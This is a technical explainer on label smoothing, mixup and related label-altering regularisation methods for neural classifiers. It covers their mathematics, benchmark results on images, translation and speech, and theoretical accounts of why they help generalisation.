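# Label smoothing, mixup and related changes to training labels: what they do and why they help generalisation

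## What label smoothing and mixup do to a training label

Label smoothing and mixup train a classifier, usually a neural network, on deliberately altered labels. Label smoothing takes a little probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. Mixup averages the inputs and labels of pairs of training examples and trains the network on the results. Both often raise accuracy on data the network has never seen, even though the altered labels seem less accurate than the originals. For example, label smoothing might label a photograph of a cat as one per cent lorry. *Regularisation in neural networks* (2026), a survey of techniques against overfitting, classifies both as methods that change the training data rather than the network.

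### From scores to a loss

A classifier with K classes turns each input into K raw scores, the logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

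For each training example there is also a target q, the vector of class probabilities that the network should output. Ordinary datasets supply a one-hot label, with 1 for the annotated class and 0 for every other class. A target that gives probability to more than one class is a soft target. The usual measure of mismatch between target and output is the cross-entropy,

loss = −(q₁ log p₁ + … + q_K log p_K),

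which for a one-hot label shrinks to a single term, minus the log of the probability of the annotated class. Standard training means minimising the average of this loss over the original examples with their one-hot labels. Theorists call it empirical risk minimisation.

People want a classifier to generalise, which means performing well on data not used in training, but training directly improves its fit to the training targets. The fit is exact when the network's output matches the target on every training example. Fitting a one-hot label exactly is much harder than classifying the example correctly. A correct classification only requires the annotated class to have the highest logit, by any margin, while an exact fit requires that class to have a probability of 1, which the softmax never produces from finite logits.

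Suppose there are ten classes and the correct logit exceeds each of the other nine by a gap g. The loss is then log(1 + 9e^(−g)), which is about 0.06 at a gap of 5, 0.0004 at 10 and 0.00000002 at 20. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even though the classification is right in all three cases. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights and biases of its last layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss without changing any decision. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, also tends to widen the gaps. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − qₖ, the predicted probability minus the label's probability. For the annotated class this is pₖ − 1, which stays negative however large the logit becomes.

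Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this growth never ends for linear classifiers, provided that some linear classifier gets the whole training set right, but that the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the result to a broad class of deep networks, including those with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it). Their proof covers two-class problems trained with the exponential loss, a close relative of cross-entropy, and applies once the training loss has fallen below a threshold that depends on the network. Doubling an already large gap requires roughly squaring the number of steps, and the penalty on large weights that most training recipes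 include stops the growth altogether. Real networks therefore end up with finite logits, but the one-hot labels don't determine their size.

### Label smoothing

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, a paper mostly about the design of image-recognition networks. They saw two dangers in ever-wider gaps. A network that learns to give full probability to every training label may not generalise, and large gaps, combined with a gradient that never leaves the range from −1 to 1, make the network slow to adapt. Their remedy replaces the one-hot label y with

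y′ₖ = (1 − ε)yₖ + ε/K for every class k,

where the smoothing strength ε is the share of probability spread evenly over the classes.

With K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. If the annotated class is the third, the label changes from

[0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]

to

[0.01, 0.01, 0.91, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01].

The correct class keeps 0.91 rather than 0.90 because the method spreads probability over all the classes, including the correct one. Szegedy and colleagues used the same ε on ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. There, the correct class keeps 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. No entry of a smoothed label is 0 or 1, so a network can match it with finite logits.

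The 2015 paper contains two interpretations of the formula. In the first, the label is random. It remains the annotated class with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise drawn from all K classes with equal probability. The smoothed label lists the probability of each outcome. In the second, the label is unchanged, and the loss gains a term that grows as the network's predictions move away from equal probability for every class. Both interpretations describe the same loss, so no experiment on label smoothing alone can distinguish them, but they suggest different reasons why the method might work.

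### Mixup

Label smoothing leaves the input untouched. A blurred cat and a perfectly sharp one get the same 0.91, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to how networks express doubt, treats this as a weakness that mixup avoids. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two training examples at random, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ), and train the network on

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

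ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

with the same mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, in both lines.

Take a cat, a dog and λ = 0.7. Where a pixel has brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture, the mixed picture has 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The result looks like a cat with a faint dog laid over it. In a ten-class problem with cat as the first class and dog as the second, the target is

[0.7, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0].

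If both pictures show cats, mixing them changes the input but leaves the target one-hot. With ten classes of equal size, about one pair in ten shares a class.

If the cat picture and λ = 0.7 stay fixed and the partner is drawn at random from ten equally common classes, the average mixup target is 0.73 for cat and 0.03 for every other class, exactly as in label smoothing with ε = 0.3. But in any single mixed example, the remaining 0.3 goes to the class of the second picture, which is blended into the input with the same weight.

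Zhang and colleagues draw λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to (λ(1 − λ))^(α−1). The distribution is symmetric around one half, and α controls how evenly the two examples are mixed.

| α | Distribution of λ | Average weight of the lighter example |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | almost always near 0 or 1, so mixup becomes standard training | close to 0 |
| 0.2 | U-shaped, heavy at both ends | 0.10 |
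| 1 | every value equally likely | 0.25 |
| 8 | a hump around one half | 0.40 |
| very large | almost exactly one half | close to 0.50 |

The published settings span most of this range. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.2 or 0.4. At 0.2, the lighter example has a weight below 0.05 in nearly six pairs out of ten, so most of the training pictures are close to ordinary photographs. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, benchmarks of tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, they used α = 1, and in tests with deliberately corrupted labels they used values up to 32. Two networks "trained with mixup" may therefore have seen very different data. Mixup adds little computation, because the code mixes each batch with a shuffled copy of itself.

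Mixup came from a principle called vicinal risk minimisation. Ideally, training would minimise a classifier's average loss over the whole population from which the data come. That population isn't available, so standard training uses the n training examples instead, each with weight 1/n, and gives no weight to anything between them. A large network can reduce this average loss by memorising the examples, which leaves its behaviour elsewhere unconstrained. In *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), Chapelle, Weston and colleagues proposed replacing each training input with a small cloud of probability around it, called its vicinity, and minimising the average loss over the clouds. They credited Vladimir Vapnik with an earlier sketch of the idea. Every point in a cloud has the same label as the original input. With a Gaussian cloud, the method amounts to adding random noise to the inputs, and with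 a cloud of shifted and rotated copies, it is ordinary data augmentation.

Zhang and colleagues objected that augmentation of this kind requires someone to know which changes to an input are harmless, and that the vicinity of each example covers only one class, so nothing determines what happens between classes. In mixup, the vicinity of an example runs along straight lines to every other training example, whatever its class, and the label changes along the way. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting training distribution as spanning the line segments that connect all pairs of examples. "Vicinity" is a loose term here, because the midpoint between a cat and a lorry is not near either of them, and the principle alone gives no reason why a half-and-half label should be right there. Zhang and colleagues justify the choice on the grounds that a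 straight line is about the simplest way for a prediction to get from one example to another.

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, group label smoothing, mixup and vicinal risk minimisation into one family. Each method replaces the distribution of the training data with another one and then minimises the average loss as usual. Their effects differ even for a linear predictor with squared error. For that case, Hanselle and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise on the inputs acts as a penalty on the squared weights, that label smoothing (with two classes coded as +1 and −1) shrinks the solution by a constant factor, and that mixup gives the same solution as standard training. They also give examples in which mixup does change the solution when the loss is cross-entropy or the predictor is non-linear in its input. Any effect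 mixup has on a neural network must therefore come from the cross-entropy loss, the non-linearity, or both.

### Close relatives

Several other methods change the label or do something close to it. Each differs from label smoothing or mixup in one respect, which makes them useful for comparison.

*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) cuts a rectangle out of one image, fills the hole with the same region of another image, and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. With λ = 0.7, the pasted patch covers 30 per cent of the picture, and the target is again 0.7 for the first image's label and 0.3 for the second's. Each pixel comes from only one of the two images, so they don't overlap transparently as they do in mixup.

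*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) applies mixup at a randomly chosen layer of the network. It runs both examples up to that layer, averages their activations and their labels with the same λ, and continues from there to the output. If the input is the only layer that can be chosen, the method is plain mixup.

The confidence penalty changes the loss and keeps the one-hot labels. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017), Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues subtract β times the entropy of the network's output from the loss. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability, so confident predictions have less subtracted from their loss. Szegedy and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in 2015 but had not tried it.

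*DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) actually carries out the random replacement described in the first reading of label smoothing. It gives each example in each batch a fixed chance of receiving a label drawn at random from all classes. At a rate of 0.1 with ten classes, an example has its correct label with probability 0.91 and each wrong label with probability 0.01, so the average label, and therefore the average gradient, is the same as under label smoothing. On LeNet, a small early network, random replacement lowered the error compared with standard training, while the equivalent soft targets left it about the same. A result from one network is thin evidence, but it suggests that the randomness can matter as well as the average.

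Distillation takes its soft targets from another network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, train a small student network to match the class probabilities of a large teacher, usually alongside the true labels. They first divide the logits of both networks by a number above 1, the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even. For example, at a temperature of 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A good teacher gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and the student learns from such differences between the wrong classes. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) shows that label smoothing is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability for any input, so it provides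 no such information.

### Four explanations

Researchers have given four main explanations of why changed labels improve generalisation. The first is that the network fits a different target, which is logits a finite distance apart for label smoothing and a different function between the training examples for mixup. The second is that the changed labels add a penalty to the ordinary loss that reduces overfitting, as other penalties do. The third is that many labels may be uncertain or wrong, so that a soft target describes them better than a one-hot label can. The fourth is that the changed labels may alter which features the network learns, meaning the input patterns it uses to predict the class.

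## How much accuracy they add in practice

Label smoothing and mixup produce real but mostly small gains in accuracy. On ImageNet, label smoothing typically adds 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points to the accuracy of a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters), and mixup adds between almost zero and about 1.5. Mixup's gains are larger on small datasets such as CIFAR. Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, sometimes gain several points and sometimes lose one or two.

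Differences of this size should be compared with the variation between runs of the same code, which start from different random weights and take the images in a different order. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that has long been the standard test case, with 100 different random seeds. Its accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so a gain of 0.2 points could easily be luck if it comes from one run with a change to the labels and one without. The seed used for the paper's main results happened to score 0.13 points above the average of the 100 runs.

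Accuracy here is top-1 accuracy, the share of test examples for which the network's highest-scoring class is the correct one. Error is the remainder.

### Label smoothing on images

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, which introduced label smoothing, reports the ImageNet error of one network, Inception-v2, as changes are added one after another. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowered the error from 23.1 to 22.8 per cent, and the paper reports a usual gain of about 0.2 points. The next change, replacing one large filter with a stack of small ones, lowered the error by 1.2 points, four times as much as label smoothing did.

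*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) also adds training changes one on top of another, in three networks. Label smoothing raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50-D (a slightly modified ResNet-50) from 77.91 to 78.31 per cent, that of Inception-v3 from 78.19 to 78.40, and that of MobileNet, a small network, from 72.83 to 72.93. Accuracy rose in all three, but the gain for MobileNet is no bigger than the noise.

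Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) report the best recent measurements, with standard deviations, in *MaxSup*. They trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, with and without label smoothing. They trained the ResNets for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and increased the smoothing strength linearly during training instead of keeping it fixed.

| Network | ImageNet, one-hot | ImageNet, smoothed | CIFAR-100, one-hot | CIFAR-100, smoothed |
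|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.09 ± 0.12 | 69.54 ± 0.15 | 76.16 ± 0.18 | 77.05 ± 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.41 ± 0.10 | 76.91 ± 0.11 | 78.69 ± 0.16 | 78.88 ± 0.13 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.96 ± 0.18 | 77.37 ± 0.15 | 79.11 ± 0.21 | 79.19 ± 0.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.40 ± 0.12 | 71.61 ± 0.09 | 68.06 ± 0.06 | 69.65 ± 0.08 |

The half-point gain for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is several times the run-to-run variation. The 1.4-point gain for ResNet-101 is less impressive because its baseline was weak. Without smoothing, that network did worse than the ResNet-50 with half its layers, and Zhang and colleagues got 78.0 per cent from a ResNet-101 with ordinary labels and the same number of epochs. Smoothing seems to have partly made up for a training setup that didn't suit the network. On CIFAR-100, two of the four gains are clear and the other two are within the noise.

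Outside these benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found gains of 1.1 points on a dataset of bird species (80.88 to 81.96) and 1.4 on one of car models (90.27 to 91.64), where the classes differ only in details. A small vision transformer, DeiT-Small, gained 1.7 points on ImageNet. In their test on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest, smoothing raised overall test accuracy from 76.8 to 80.5 per cent. Accuracy rose from 75.3 to 81.1 on the large classes but fell from 90.4 to 75.4 on the medium-sized ones.

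### Label smoothing in translation, speech and code

A translation model is also a classifier. At each step it chooses the next piece of a word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so label smoothing applies without modification. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used ε = 0.1 throughout and also tested other values on English-to-German translation:

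| Smoothing strength ε | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.47 | 25.7 |

Smoothing worsened the model's perplexity but improved its translations, as measured by BLEU. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gives to the actual next piece of text. A perplexity of 4.67 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 4.67 options. BLEU scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

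Smoothing can raise perplexity without making the translations worse. It trains the model to give about a tenth of its probability to pieces other than the correct one. If its only effect were to multiply the probability of every correct piece by 0.9, perplexity would rise from 4.67 to 4.67 / 0.9 = 5.19. The measured rise was about half as large, so it doesn't imply that the model learned less German. The translations came from beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step, so they depend mostly on how the candidates rank.

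*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) tested whether softening an ordinary model's probabilities after training gives the same benefit as label smoothing. Dividing the logits of a model trained on one-hot labels by a temperature raised its BLEU score slightly, but not to the level of the smoothed model. The smoothed model's likelihood (the measure behind perplexity) was still worse at every temperature. Smoothing must therefore have changed something in the network that adjusting the temperature can't reproduce.

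Half a BLEU point is a moderate gain. In the same experiments, removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the score by 1.2 points. *Sentence-wise Smooth Regularization for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2018) found that label smoothing alone raised BLEU from 31.88 to 32.20 on a smaller German-to-English dataset.

Results from neighbouring tasks mostly agree. *Label Smoothing Improves Neural Source Code Summarization* (2023) compares several models that describe program code in words, each trained with and without smoothing. Smoothing improved every model on two of the datasets and most models on the third. Code2seq gained the most, with an 8.3 per cent increase in its BLEU score. The largest effect in the literature may be in speech recognition. *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020)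 lists a published result on recordings of read *Wall Street Journal* text, in which the share of wrong words fell by a quarter, from 8.9 to 6.7 per cent, but this is a single result from one older architecture.

### Mixup on images, speech and tables

Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks on ImageNet for 90 and for 200 epochs. The table gives their error rates in per cent. ResNeXt-101 is a variant of ResNet-101 with parallel branches.

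| Network | α | 90 epochs, standard | 90 epochs, mixup | 200 epochs, standard | 200 epochs, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.2 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 20.1 |

At 90 epochs, mixup lowers ResNet-50's error by 0.2 points, which is within the noise, and the standard-training figures for the two ResNets come from another group's paper. At 200 epochs, the gains are 1.2 to 1.5 points, far above the noise. The extra training lowered error only with mixup, so a test on a short schedule can miss most of the benefit.

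On ImageNet, mixup gave higher accuracy than standard training when α was between 0.1 and 0.4, but large values led to underfitting, meaning the network did badly even on its training images.

Mixup gives larger gains on CIFAR than on ImageNet. With an 18-layer ResNet, α = 1 and 200 epochs, it lowered the error from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6 to 21.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. For two bigger networks, it lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 3.8 and 3.7 per cent to 2.7. On CIFAR-100, the first network's error fell from 19.4 to 17.5 per cent and the second's from 19.0 to 16.8. Mixup removed at least a quarter of the errors on CIFAR-10, compared with about 6 per cent on ImageNet at 200 epochs.

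Zhang and colleagues used 65,000 one-second recordings of 30 spoken commands and mixed the spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. With VGG-11, a mid-sized convolutional network, the test error fell from 4.6 to 3.4 per cent at α = 0.2. With the much smaller LeNet, it rose from 10.3 per cent to 10.8 at α = 0.1 and 11.3 at α = 0.2.

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" also reports results on six small tabular datasets from a public repository. Mixup lowered the error on five and left it unchanged on the sixth. I would not rely much on these figures, because some of the gains look large only because the baseline was so poor. On Arcene, for example, the error fell from 57.6 to 48.0 per cent, but Arcene has only two classes, so the baseline was worse than random guessing and mixup was barely better. The networks also trained for only ten epochs, which is very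 few steps on a dataset with a hundred or so rows.

### CutMix and combined recipes

Most modern image recipes use several of these methods at once, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy each one adds. For example, *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* added mixup after label smoothing and lengthened training from 120 to 200 epochs in the same step. Accuracy rose from 78.31 to 79.15 per cent for ResNet-50-D, from 78.40 to 78.77 for Inception-v3 and from 72.93 to 73.28 for MobileNet. Mixup probably accounts for most of the gain, since longer training alone did not improve Zhang and colleagues' standard ResNet-50.

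The effect of label changes is much harder to isolate when the whole training recipe changes. Wightman and colleagues list the results of different recipes on an unmodified ResNet-50. The original 2015 recipe reached 75.3 per cent accuracy, and their own longest one reached 80.4. The longer recipe added mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, but it also raised the number of epochs from 90 to 600 and changed the optimiser, loss, learning-rate schedule, image augmentation and weight penalty. These results therefore don't show how much of the five-point gain came from the label changes.

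Unlike Zhang and colleagues' original mixup, their recipes also mix the images without averaging the labels. The network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and the target is "yes" for both of the mixed classes, whatever their shares of the image. Wightman and colleagues found this more effective than targets that sum to 1, and argue that a person could probably recognise both objects in a mixed image.

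Experiments that remove one ingredient and keep the rest are more informative. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) reports a well-known example for DeiT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The full recipe, with label smoothing, mixup, CutMix and several other augmentations, reached 81.8 per cent on ImageNet. Removing one of the two mixing methods lowered this to 78.7 or 80.0, depending on which one, and removing both lowered it to 75.8. A six-point drop is very large by ImageNet standards, but the other settings stayed as they were tuned for the full recipe, so the reduced versions might have done better with their own tuning. Removing repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of an image in the same batch, also lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. Transformers have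 fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks do, and seem to need heavy augmentation of some kind.

A newer comparison gives more mixed results. In *TreemapMix*, Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026) trained four compact vision transformers on ImageNet for 110 epochs, with three seeds each and the same recipe apart from the mixing. Every version used ordinary single-image augmentation such as cropping and colour changes.

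| Network | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix | Mixup or CutMix at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Wee | 77.94 | 76.22 | 76.13 | 76.20 |
| ViT-Little | 79.43 | 78.64 | 79.12 | 78.84 |
| ViT-Medium | 79.80 | 79.80 | 80.23 | 80.04 |
| ViT-Betwixt | 80.28 | 80.84 | 81.23 | 81.09 |

Mixing lowered the smallest network's accuracy by about 1.7 points and raised the largest network's by between 0.6 and 1.0. The standard deviations are between 0.04 and 0.22 points. DeiT-B is larger than any of the four networks and trained for 300 epochs, so a gain fits the trend, but the trend doesn't account for how large its gain was.

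The two experiments differ on whether adding mixup to CutMix improves accuracy. For DeiT-B, adding either method to the other helped. In Bassam and colleagues' table, CutMix alone is slightly more accurate than the combination for three of the four networks. *Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* (2024) also found that CutMix clearly helped a vision transformer on ImageNet and that adding mixup then lowered its accuracy. The paper attributes the drop to a shift in variance. Averaging two unrelated pixel values in equal parts halves their variance, so mixup trains the network on images with less contrast than those it will be used on, whereas CutMix leaves each pixel unchanged.

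CutMix doesn't always beat mixup. In the benchmark *OpenMixup* (2022), ResNet-18 reached 69.98 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with mixup and 68.95 with CutMix after 100 epochs. ResNet-50 scored almost the same with both, at 77.12 with mixup and 77.17 with CutMix.

### Why data, model size and training length matter

Most of this variation makes sense if the methods mainly help networks that would otherwise overfit. A network trained on CIFAR for 200 epochs sees each of the 50,000 training images 200 times, so it has many chances to memorise them. Mixup makes this harder because 50,000 images form more than a billion pairs, which can be mixed with any weight, so the network almost never sees the same input twice. Label smoothing adds no new inputs, but it stops the loss from falling indefinitely as the gaps between logits grow.

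By contrast, a network that is too small for its data, or that stops training early, hasn't yet learnt the training set, and mixing makes the task harder. LeNet on the speech commands and ViT-Wee on ImageNet are both examples. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast between datasets when they trained only on half-and-half averages. The error on the real training images stayed very low on CIFAR-10 but rose considerably on ImageNet. They conjectured that larger networks would tolerate stronger mixing.

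Bassam and colleagues tested the effect of longer training directly by retraining the two smallest networks for 320 epochs, with and without the random choice between mixup and CutMix. Mixing had lowered ViT-Little's accuracy by 0.6 points after 110 epochs, but raised it by 0.6 after 320 (from 81.12% to 81.74%). For ViT-Wee, the loss shrank from 1.7 points to 0.6 (80.37% without mixing, 79.73% with it). However, very long training with mixup can lower accuracy again.

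Wightman and colleagues use more regularisation for longer training. Of their recipes for 100, 300 and 600 epochs, only the longest uses label smoothing. For ResNet-152, which is three times as deep as ResNet-50, stronger mixup and other augmentation raised accuracy from 81.8 to 82.4 per cent.

The evidence that small datasets benefit more is weaker for label smoothing. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) calls label smoothing particularly crucial for translation with little data, but the gain was 0.3 BLEU points on the small German-to-English dataset, against 0.5 on the 4.5 million sentence pairs used for the original transformer. In Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, the small MobileNetV2 gained most, while ResNet-101, which should be the most prone to overfitting, gained almost nothing. Protection from overfitting therefore explains at most part of label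 smoothing's benefit.

### Present use

Label smoothing and mixup remain common in image classification. Zhou and colleagues describe label smoothing as prevalent in image recognition and translation, and Bassam and colleagues describe mixup and CutMix as widely used in modern training recipes. The methods are attractive partly because they add little training time. Bassam and colleagues found that mixing pairs of images slowed data loading by less than 5 per cent, and a training program can avoid some of that delay by preparing the next batch while it processes the current one.

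Developers usually pretrain large language models with plain cross-entropy, using the token (word or piece of a word) that actually comes next as a one-hot label. The translation results suggest why smoothing has little appeal here. Developers judge pretraining largely by how much probability a model gives to unseen text, and smoothing lowered that probability. Smoothing also causes a problem when a model generates text by random sampling. A model that matched targets with ε = 0.1 exactly would spread a tenth of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, so it would produce an arbitrary token at about one position in ten unless the sampling procedure excluded unlikely tokens. Translation systems could use smoothing without this problem because beam search hardly ever selects such tokens.

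Overfitting is also less of a problem when a model sees most of its training text only once or a few times. A further difficulty with mixup is that words, unlike pixel values, can't be averaged directly, so it has to average the vectors that represent them inside the network.

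## View one, for label smoothing: the network fits a finite target

The simplest explanation of label smoothing is that it changes where training settles. With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit exceeds the others by more, whereas with a smoothed label it is lowest at a fixed and fairly modest gap. A network flexible enough to produce almost any logits on its training examples should end up near that gap. It is harder to explain why this should help the network do better on new data.

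### The best logit gap

Cross-entropy on a single example is lowest when the output probabilities equal the target. In a smoothed label, the correct class has probability 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class has ε/K. The softmax turns a gap of g between two logits into a ratio of e^g between their probabilities, so the best gap between the correct logit and each of the others satisfies

e^g = (1 − ε + ε/K) / (ε/K) = 1 + K(1 − ε)/ε,

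which gives

g = ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.1, the gap is ln 91, or about 4.5, for ten classes and ln 9001, or about 9.1, for a thousand. It grows with K because each wrong class gets a smaller share of the same 0.1 of probability. The smoothing strength has a fairly weak effect, since halving ε widens the gap by only about 0.7. An exact fit also requires all the wrong classes to have the same logit.

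The table shows the loss for ten classes when the correct logit leads all the others by the same gap.

| Gap | Loss with a one-hot label | Loss with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | 1.80 |

Past the best gap, the smoothed loss rises almost in proportion to the gap, because the network gives the wrong classes less than their 0.01 each. The smallest reachable loss is the entropy of the label itself,

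−(1 − ε + ε/K) ln(1 − ε + ε/K) − (K − 1)(ε/K) ln(ε/K),

which at ε = 0.1 is about 0.50 for ten classes and 1.01 for a thousand. A training loss of 0.5 can therefore be a perfect fit, and comparing the training losses of a smoothed and an unsmoothed network is meaningless.

Real networks settle near the predicted gap. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* compares two ResNet-50-D networks, one trained with smoothing and one without. For each ImageNet validation image, it measures the gap between the highest logit and the average of the others. With smoothing, the gaps centred on 9.1 and included fewer extreme values. Neither network had trained on these images, so the finite gap carried over to new data. The measurement uses the highest logit whether or not it belongs to the correct class, so it doesn't show that the smoothed network was more accurate.

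### Unlimited data would leave the decisions unchanged

Some inputs are ambiguous. Suppose that an input belongs to class k with true probability ηₖ, and that the training data contain unlimited examples of it, labelled in those proportions. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss on this input equals the loss against its average target. The best prediction is therefore

pₖ = (1 − ε)ηₖ + ε/K.

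*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) calls the best prediction under label smoothing a "softened" version of the true probabilities. Suppose a blurred picture is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the best prediction is 0.64 for cat, 0.28 for dog and 0.01 for each of the other eight.

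Smoothing multiplies the difference between any two class probabilities by 1 − ε, here from 0.40 to 0.36, so the most probable class stays the same for any ε below 1. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) proves this even when the smoothing strength varies from input to input, provided the chance of replacing the correct label with a wrong one stays below (K − 1)/K. This condition is the same as ε < 1, because label smoothing returns a share ε/K to the correct class.

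With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, training with smoothed or standard labels would therefore lead to the same decision on every input. Any gain in accuracy must come from the limits of real training: too few examples, a network that can't represent the best prediction, or training that stops before reaching it. Xia and colleagues make a similar point about confidence: smoothing the true probabilities doesn't change which inputs have the most certain answers, but a network's confidence follows that order only where the network fits the data well.

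The shortage of examples seems to be the most important of these limits. Most training images appear with only one label, and a large network can classify all of them correctly in many ways that give different predictions on new images. Accuracy on new data therefore depends on which solution training finds, and label smoothing could change which one it finds.

### Widest margin or tightest cluster

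Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, worked out how the choice changes in the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a single logit, z = w·x. The sign of z decides the class. To simplify the notation, they flip the sign of every input in one class, so that a positive z always means a correct answer. Their loss for one example is

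(1 − s) × cross-entropy + s × f(z),

where s is a strength between 0 and 1 and f is any convex function (one that curves upwards) that treats z and −z alike. Label smoothing is one case, with s = ε and a particular f.

Without label smoothing, the weights grow forever if some linear classifier gets the whole training set right. Soudry and colleagues proved this, and also showed that the direction of the weights, which matters more for accuracy than their size, approaches the maximum-margin direction. This direction puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and the other examples don't affect where it ends up, however many there are.

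With f, the loss for each example has a single minimum at a finite logit, z\*. For label smoothing with two classes and ε = 0.1, z\* is ln 19, about 2.9. The total loss would be lowest if every training example had this logit. One set of weights generally can't achieve that, so training gathers the logits as closely around z\* as it can. An example far on the correct side of the boundary now affects the weights just as one close to it does.

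### Why the weights line up with Fisher's discriminant

The tightest cluster has a classical description. Suppose the inputs, after the sign flip, follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The proof has four steps.

1. The logit z = w·x is also Gaussian, with mean m = w·μ and a standard deviation σ given by σ² = wᵀΣw. The average loss therefore depends on w only through m and σ.
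2. Doubling w doubles both m and σ. Each direction of w therefore has its own fixed ratio r = σ/m, and the length of w only sets the scale.
3. For a fixed mean, a wider spread raises the average of a convex function. If two directions can reach the same m, the one with the smaller σ has the lower loss. The best w must therefore have the smallest possible r.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w·μ)² is at most (wᵀΣw)(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), with equality only when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. This direction gives the smallest r.

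Σ⁻¹μ is the linear discriminant that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It gives more weight to inputs that separate the classes reliably and less to those that vary a lot. If two unrelated inputs both have mean 1, but the first has standard deviation 1 and the second 2, Fisher's rule gives the second a quarter of the weight of the first and classifies 86.8 per cent of new examples correctly. Equal weights would give 81.4 per cent, and ignoring the second input would give 84.1 per cent.

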